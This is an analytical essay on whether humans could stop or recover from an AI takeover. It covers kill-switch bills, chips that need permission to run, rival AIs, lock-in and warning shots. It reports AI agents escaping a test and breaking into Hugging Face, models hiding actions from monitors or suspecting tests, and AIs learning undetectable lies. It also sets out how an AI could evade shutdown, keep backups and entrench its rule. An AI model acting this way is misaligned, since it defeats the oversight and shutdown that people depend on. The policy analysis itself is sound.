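Pressure for a power to shut down AI systems grew in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and the heads of rival companies supported him. Hall reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. In June, while disputing the order against its models, Anthropic had said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

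Voluntary promises could help with the first three steps of the ladder, where the developer has the information and the controls. They work only if the company has decided in advance what it will do. The legal scholar Eran Kahana told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". For example, a rule that stopped any internal test as soon as an agent gained forbidden internet access would have ended OpenAI's test in May, without anyone having to judge how serious the problem was. It would also stop some harmless tests, but that seems a small drawback. Promises can't help with a copy outside the company's control, and the company can always abandon them.

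#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require developers to be able to stop running a model, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them. After consulting the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use its shutdown powers. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, so a mistaken shutdown would be reversible.

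The incidents that could trigger an order include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the AI down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- an AI hiding its actions, intentions or abilities from a monitoring or shutdown system
- loss of control, which covers an AI gaining unauthorized access to its own weights

If officials learned that an AI had obtained its weights, they would not have to wait for deaths before acting. The bill would also settle who decides, and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order would give developers a financial reason to comply. The fines alone might not be enough, since a company that earned $10 billion a year from a model would take in about $27 million a day, but the government could also go to court.

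The bill applies only to AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The medium-sized hacking company in Colgan and colleagues' example would probably fall outside it. The developer that licensed the weights might be covered, but it would have no control over the AI unless the department's rules required it to keep some. The bill also gives the department no power over data-centre landlords, internet carriers or power companies that do not themselves run AI, so steps 5 and 6 would remain as uncertain as they are now. Colgan and colleagues make this criticism of current proposals generally, saying that they concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it.

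The AI kill switch bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July might not cover the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI had disclosed its agents' role two days earlier. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, whereas the attack began inside a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. A court might decide that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, because the bill's definition of one kind of testing requires "a controlled environment". The bill's 15-day deadline would have been too long in any case, since Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion in about two days.

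At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, he will be in a stronger position in January, when his party takes control of the House and he joins its leadership. In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy planned a bill to make developers build in a shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, quotes Democratic Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," and reports that senators of both parties expected no AI bill to move.

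California came closer to such a law in 2024. Its legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it. That bill, too, would have covered only copies under the developer's control.

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, according to Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline's quotation continues "created in the US", which reflects a weakness of any national switch. Britain could turn off data centres on its own territory but not an AI running in Virginia, and an American switch could not stop an AI running in Shenzhen. National powers would still help if an AI needed a large data centre and most of the suitable ones were in countries with such powers.

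#### Chips that need permission

Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. Officials could then shut down an AI by withholding the message, and cutting a chip's network connection would also stop it. This would work even if the data centre had backup generators, the developer was reluctant to shut the AI down, or there was a hidden copy, provided that the copy was running on chips of this kind. If each chip needed its own message, officials could turn off one cluster and leave a hospital's cluster running.

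This would fix more of the ladder's failures than any of the bills, but it would also create a new target. An attacker could halt AI services across a country by blocking the messages, or keep chips running against orders by forging them, which the AI itself could possibly do. If each permit lasted a week, chips could keep running through a lost connection, but a shutdown could also take a week. Other countries might also refuse to buy chips that the American government could turn off.

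Officials would still have to notice the AI, agree to stop it, and deal with the chips people already own, which run without waiting for a signal. At the failure rate Meta recorded, about two-thirds of those chips would still be working in five years.

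## Could rival AIs or human resistance prevent or undo a takeover?

A government that could not switch off an escaped AI might still defeat it with other AIs. Many companies and countries will have advanced systems, and people could use them to find the escaped copies, repair software and guard weapons. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that whether an AI's bid for power succeeds depends on its opponents' strength as well as its own abilities. He expects those opponents to be much better prepared than the world was in 2021, partly because they will have AI too.

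In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls this balance of power a reasonable objection to many frightening stories about AI. But he thinks the objection fails if AIs have different goals from people and are willing to coordinate against them, because the AIs that people had counted on for defence would join the attack. The outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

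How many would have to join? Suppose people directly control a share *h* of the resources that matter in a conflict, and AIs control the rest. If AIs holding a fraction *f* of the AI-controlled resources side with people, the human side has more than half of everything when

*f* > (½ − *h*)/(1 − *h*)

If people control 40% of the resources, they need the help of just over a sixth of the AIs to hold a majority, and that share rises to more than 44% if people control only 10%. Resources alone don't decide conflicts, but a balance of power would clearly protect people better before they hand most of the economy to AI than after.

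AIs from different developers could have goals that conflict with each other's as much as with people's. An AI that learned of a planned revolt might do better by reporting it, especially if people offered a reward. If it joined the revolt and few others did, its developer would probably retrain or delete it. Army officers face a similar problem when someone invites them to join a coup. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most of them try to side with whoever they expect to win.

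Karnofsky compares an AI revolt to a civil war, in which people start fighting quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. But revolts can collapse just as quickly. The Soviet coup of August 1991 lasted three days, and about half of the 457 coup attempts that Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted between 1950 and 2010 failed. We don't know what AIs would do. Cartels of rival agents often broke down in experiments, but no agent in the Hugging Face attack is known to have warned a person.

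People could also lose control without the AIs ever joining forces. Carlsmith observes that no single person or government rules the world, yet chimpanzees still have no say in how people run it. He thinks humans would be in a tenuous position if nearly all of the most capable AIs sought power in ways nobody intended and also drove most scientific and economic growth.

European empires competed fiercely in Africa in the late nineteenth century, but by 1914 they had divided up nearly all of it. Ethiopia, one of two countries that stayed independent, bought rifles from competing European powers and defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopia needed its own army to take advantage of the rivalry among those powers.

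### How far ahead are the leading systems?

An AI might not need allies if it were far enough ahead of all the others. The leads researchers can measure are short. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, which publishes the index, says the average gap since January is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

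*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. *How far behind are open models?* separates benchmarks with public data from those with private data.

| Measure | How far open models trail closed ones |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, average since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, mid-2026 (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 3.4 months |
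| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |

The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. The results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that Moonshot announced in July, also call for caution, because Moonshot chose which benchmarks to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

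None of these comparisons includes unreleased models, so Edwards and Emberson warn that their figure probably understates the true gap. The leading companies look closer to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, found weaknesses in cryptography at about the same time, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that performance is converging at the frontier.

The value of a short lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If some ability doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months puts the leader ahead by a factor of

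2^(*L*/*D*)

Jaffe and Sherburn's measure of skill at choosing experiments doubled every 14 months until December 2025. At that rate, an AI with a four-month lead would score 1.2 times as high as its rival. The measure now doubles about every three months, so the same lead gives a score 2.5 times as high. If AIs sped up research until the measure doubled every month, the score would be 16 times as high. One reason Carlsmith gives for worrying about rapid progress is that it turns a small lead in time into a large advantage in ability.

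Even a large lead takes time to use. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders did not try. An AI seeking power would not share their restraint, but it would also be short of physical means, because robots and factories take years to build. Rivals would probably catch up during those years unless the AI sabotaged their research or made a deal with them. A lead in hacking might therefore be most useful for holding other AIs back.

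### Would years of weaker AI help people prepare?

AIs of roughly human ability may be in use for several years before anyone builds far stronger ones. In that case, people would already have used AI to repair much of their software, monitor other AIs and study how AIs misbehave by the time a superintelligence arrived. Arguments that pit a superintelligence against today's institutions omit this preparation.

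In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that developers have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time they run an AI that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. All their earlier experience would come from AIs whose mistakes people could survive, and a safety method that worked on those AIs might fail on the first one that could kill everyone. In a reply the same year, Paul Christiano agreed about the critical try but denied that people could learn nothing useful beforehand.

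Christiano seems right. Engineers who test a bridge with lorries learn something about heavier loads, and people could likewise learn something about stronger AIs from weaker ones. But an AI, unlike a bridge, might deliberately behave well in tests until it was strong enough to win. How much people could learn therefore depends on whether weaker AIs would misbehave openly, which the evidence from 2026 partly addresses.

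In Karnofsky's version of the argument, human-level AIs are themselves the danger, so several years of human-level AI would not be safe. While people used AI to strengthen their defences, they would also connect more of it to the economy and run more copies.

### Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

A chess program can beat every person alive but has no power over any of them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build an argument on this difference between capability and power. They think people owe their dominance more to tools and technology than to raw intelligence, and they regard AI as another tool, comparable to electricity or the internet.

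They also expect adoption to trail technical progress by decades where mistakes could do serious harm. People can limit and monitor what an AI does, so control need not depend on giving it the right goals. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their prediction that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't mean AI will remain like earlier technologies. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute goes further in his paper *Control Inversion*. He expects AI to give people less power and absorb more of it as it becomes more capable and autonomous, according to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*. For example, a minister who approves every recommendation from an AI without being able to check any of them is no longer making the decisions, even while still in office.

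Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability does not automatically bring power, and surveys of American businesses support their view that adoption is gradual. But their argument is reassuring only while people keep exercising control. AI companies are an early exception to slow adoption, since they now let models write most of their code, and mistakes there could have serious consequences.

#### Planning in an unpredictable world

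In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a related argument about strategy that distinguishes two kinds of AI. Short-term AI produces work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. Long-term AI pursues plans that take years, and nobody can judge such a plan with confidence until someone has carried it out.

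To take over, AI with long-term goals would have to beat people helped by AI with short-term goals. Barak and Edelman compare this to a contest between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the company run by AI would have much of an advantage.

Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict, however clever the forecaster. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days, roughly as they do in weather forecasting. Data a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by only

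2 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 20 days

and data a million times as precise would extend it by 40. If business and politics work the same way, even an enormous advantage in processing information lets a planner see only slightly further ahead.

Barak and Edelman also cite army entrance tests taken by Swedish men. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if this kind of skill were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

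This is weak evidence. In the same data, executives of large companies scored higher than those of small ones, so the skill may well help. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a mind far outside the human range.

An AI could do without long forecasts because money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future. It could collect them first and decide later how to use them. One reader of the essay commented that an AI would need to find only one strategy that people could not match, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such strategy exists.

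Chess offers another reason for doubt, which they acknowledge in a footnote. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs consistently beat programs playing alone. There seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since DeepMind released AlphaZero, presumably because the human players no longer added anything. Politics is much less predictable than chess, but human advisers could become unnecessary there too.

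Evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. The models' weaknesses in Epoch AI's tests suggest that people still contribute judgment. The best model in TasteVal chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did, but it got a result after each one, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at work with such regular feedback.

Their argument about training has held up less well. They wrote that *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had achieved very little outside games and similarly simple settings. They also expected its learning signal to fade quickly as tasks got longer, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train agents that work for hours.

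The attack on Hugging Face also makes short-term goals less reassuring than Barak and Edelman suggest. The agents were only trying to pass a test and showed no sign of seeking lasting power, which is consistent with the essay. But people could still lose control of important systems to agents like these.

#### Prevention and deterrence

Barak and Edelman want safety researchers to put less effort into giving AIs the right goals and more into stopping AIs with the wrong ones. For example, AI coding tools could help people write much more software with a mathematical proof that it is secure. Such a proof covers only the properties people thought to specify, but it would hold against a superintelligence as well as a human hacker.

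A hostile AI would be harder to deter than a nuclear power. Nuclear powers deter one another because each knows where to strike back. Carlsmith notes that a hostile AI might not have a "return address", could keep backups, and might survive biological weapons that would kill people. People also have an advantage, since the world's infrastructure mostly suits human bodies and needs.

### Why might a takeover be permanent?

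People have overthrown many rulers who once seemed secure. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could change this by making it possible to govern by the same set of goals for millions of years or longer, which they call *lock-in*. Lock-in could follow a takeover by AI or by people using AI.

Goals that a computer stores as data need not drift. Each human generation reinterprets what the previous one wanted, but a computer can compare a file with its backups and replace any copy that has changed. Suppose a ruler keeps *k* copies in different places and each has a 1% chance of damage in a given year. If the damage occurs independently, the chance of losing every copy in the same year is

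0.01^*k*

With five copies, that is one in ten billion.

An AI need not die, because it can move to new hardware when the old hardware wears out, so rivals would have no succession to fight over. An AI that controlled infrastructure could also watch everyone and fill its police and army with copies of itself. Rebels would then have trouble meeting in secret and could not hope for soldiers to change sides.

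*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could make promises and threats irrevocable. A country could commit to retaliating against an attack even if doing so would also hurt its own people. Two countries could set up an agreement that would continue even after both regretted it. The essay also suggests that a world government's constitution could last extremely long, since no other state would exist to challenge it.

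Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his broader case that this century is unusually important. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says no in-depth technical report supports it, though he links to informal notes by Riedel. The report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later filled much of that gap.

#### Errors and disagreements

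The calculation about backups shows that data can last, but making a government last is harder. An AI ruler with a perfect record of its goals would still have to apply them in circumstances that nobody had imagined when they were recorded. If the AI keeps learning, its goals may change.

*Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) treats this as a difficult design problem and considers unchangeable guardrails unrealistic for an AI that interacts flexibly with people and other AIs. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the AI could consult fresh copies of its original self about what its goals required. But a copy a thousand years out of date might not understand the question. The ruling AI could reduce this problem by learning very little, but that would be safe only if it had no competitors.

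Damage to the copies might not be independent either, since a war or a software fault could affect all five in the same year. Copies with the same false belief also do little to correct one another, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Copies running different regions, each with its own army, could come to disagree about what to do.

Hardware decay is a smaller obstacle, because it would threaten the ruler only while people had to make the replacement chips.

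#### What ends human regimes

Dictatorships usually survive the dictator's death. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, found that 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, and that the regime survived in 92% of cases. An AI's immortality would therefore remove a fairly minor threat to its rule.

Insiders are a major threat to authoritarian rulers. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, popular uprisings 32 and foreign intervention 16. An AI ruler whose officers were loyal copies of itself would be protected from coups, the most common of these threats. So the loyalty of copies, which is still largely untested, matters more to lock-in than an AI's lifespan.

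Popular resistance also depends partly on winning over people the regime needs. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that 53% of nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Large campaigns often won after soldiers or officials stopped obeying orders. People could try to win over the human technicians an AI relied on, but not if robots had replaced them.

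Conquests often end, but the conquered people do not always benefit. The Mongols ruled all of China for about 90 years before a Chinese dynasty replaced them. Spain ruled Mexico for three centuries, and the end of its rule in 1821 did not bring back the Aztec state. An AI regime could likewise fall to a software fault or a rival AI without power returning to people. The argument for catastrophe therefore requires only that humans never regain power, which is a much weaker claim than that an AI regime would lock in its rule for millions of years.

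### Would smaller failures prompt people to act in time?

Carlsmith uses *correction* to mean noticing that an AI is seeking power and stopping it. In 2021, he estimated a 40% chance that AIs' efforts to gain power would permanently disempower nearly everyone if those efforts had already caused, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. So he thought it more likely than not that people would avoid permanent defeat even after such a disaster. He put the probability of the whole chain of events by 2070, from building such AIs to existential catastrophe, at about 5%, and raised it to more than 10% in 2022.

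He is hopeful partly because of *warning shots*. Weaker AIs are easier to stop and worse at judging what they can get away with, so people will probably catch some of them lying, escaping or taking resources. Each serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or changes in what customers will buy. A frightening enough failure might produce a worldwide ban that had previously seemed impossible.

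Carlsmith mentions several technologies that people have limited. Accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in some countries, fewer states have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and people have avoided cloning humans.

He also gives several reasons why correction might fail:

- Developers might remove the symptom and leave the cause. An AI that they penalize for lying may learn to tell only lies that they won't detect.
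- More capable AIs can better predict which attempts will fail, so warnings could become rarer even if the problem remained.
- Some companies might continue despite the warnings. If safer systems cost more or work less well, cautious companies will fall behind.
- AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from one failure before the next.

Climate change is his example of a warning that was not enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions continued. AI failures could be more immediate and easier to attribute, so people might respond faster.

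The Hugging Face attack is the kind of warning Carlsmith had in mind. The response so far has been partial. OpenAI paused some training and improved its monitoring, but the main bill on shutting AI down was still in committee four months later.

He also worries that an AI that understands the benefits of power may understand the consequences of getting caught, which would make the period of obvious misbehaviour short or nonexistent. In the attack, OpenAI's agents were able to break into a well-known company but made little effort to hide from people, so there is at least some time between AIs becoming able to carry out such a break-in and becoming able to conceal it.

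Test results for later models are harder to interpret. Claude Mythos 5.2 behaved better than Mythos 5 in sandbox tests, but it often suspected it was being tested. Anthropic may have fixed the problem, or the tests may no longer reveal it.

Leaders at AI companies share the concern about speed. Clark reproduces a statement signed by, among others, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and warn of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outpace people's capacity to understand or control it. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI research. These methods would address the last reason on Carlsmith's list if countries agreed to use them.

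### Which losses could people recover from?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that control exists at different levels. People can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. Hugging Face lost control of some of its servers but could still lock the agents out. OpenAI lost control of its agents but not of the computers running their models.

The amount of damage is a poor guide to whether people can recover. The Second World War destroyed much of Germany's housing and transport, yet West German output passed its pre-war level within about a decade. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. Unlike rubble or contamination, an AI that still had power could actively prevent repairs or undo them.

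| What people have lost | What they would need to recover it |
|---|---|
| Servers or accounts | Backups and control of the network |
| A power grid or a factory | Spare parts, and staff who can run it by hand |
| An economy that works without AI | Replacement systems and years of retraining |
| Military force and the means of production | Allies, possibly including other AIs, that could defeat the ruler |
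| Lives | Nothing could bring them back |

The third of these losses becomes harder to reverse as people grow more dependent on AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of "irreversible entanglement", in which people cannot remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse. Military dependence is especially hard to undo, because a country that removed AI from its forces would be at the mercy of any country that kept it. "Irreversible" is probably too strong while people can replace one AI with another or relearn the work. But a company that has dismissed its engineers may need years to train new ones, which is more time than an AI acting against people would allow.

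People might also decide that regaining control would do too much damage. Carlsmith imagines an AI with so many backups that people could not delete them all without shutting down the internet or destroying every computer, or one with weapons that made further conflict ruinous. People might then share power with it or try to confine it to a limited domain. He doubts that this would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more power. Such a truce would help people only if their power grew faster than the AI's.
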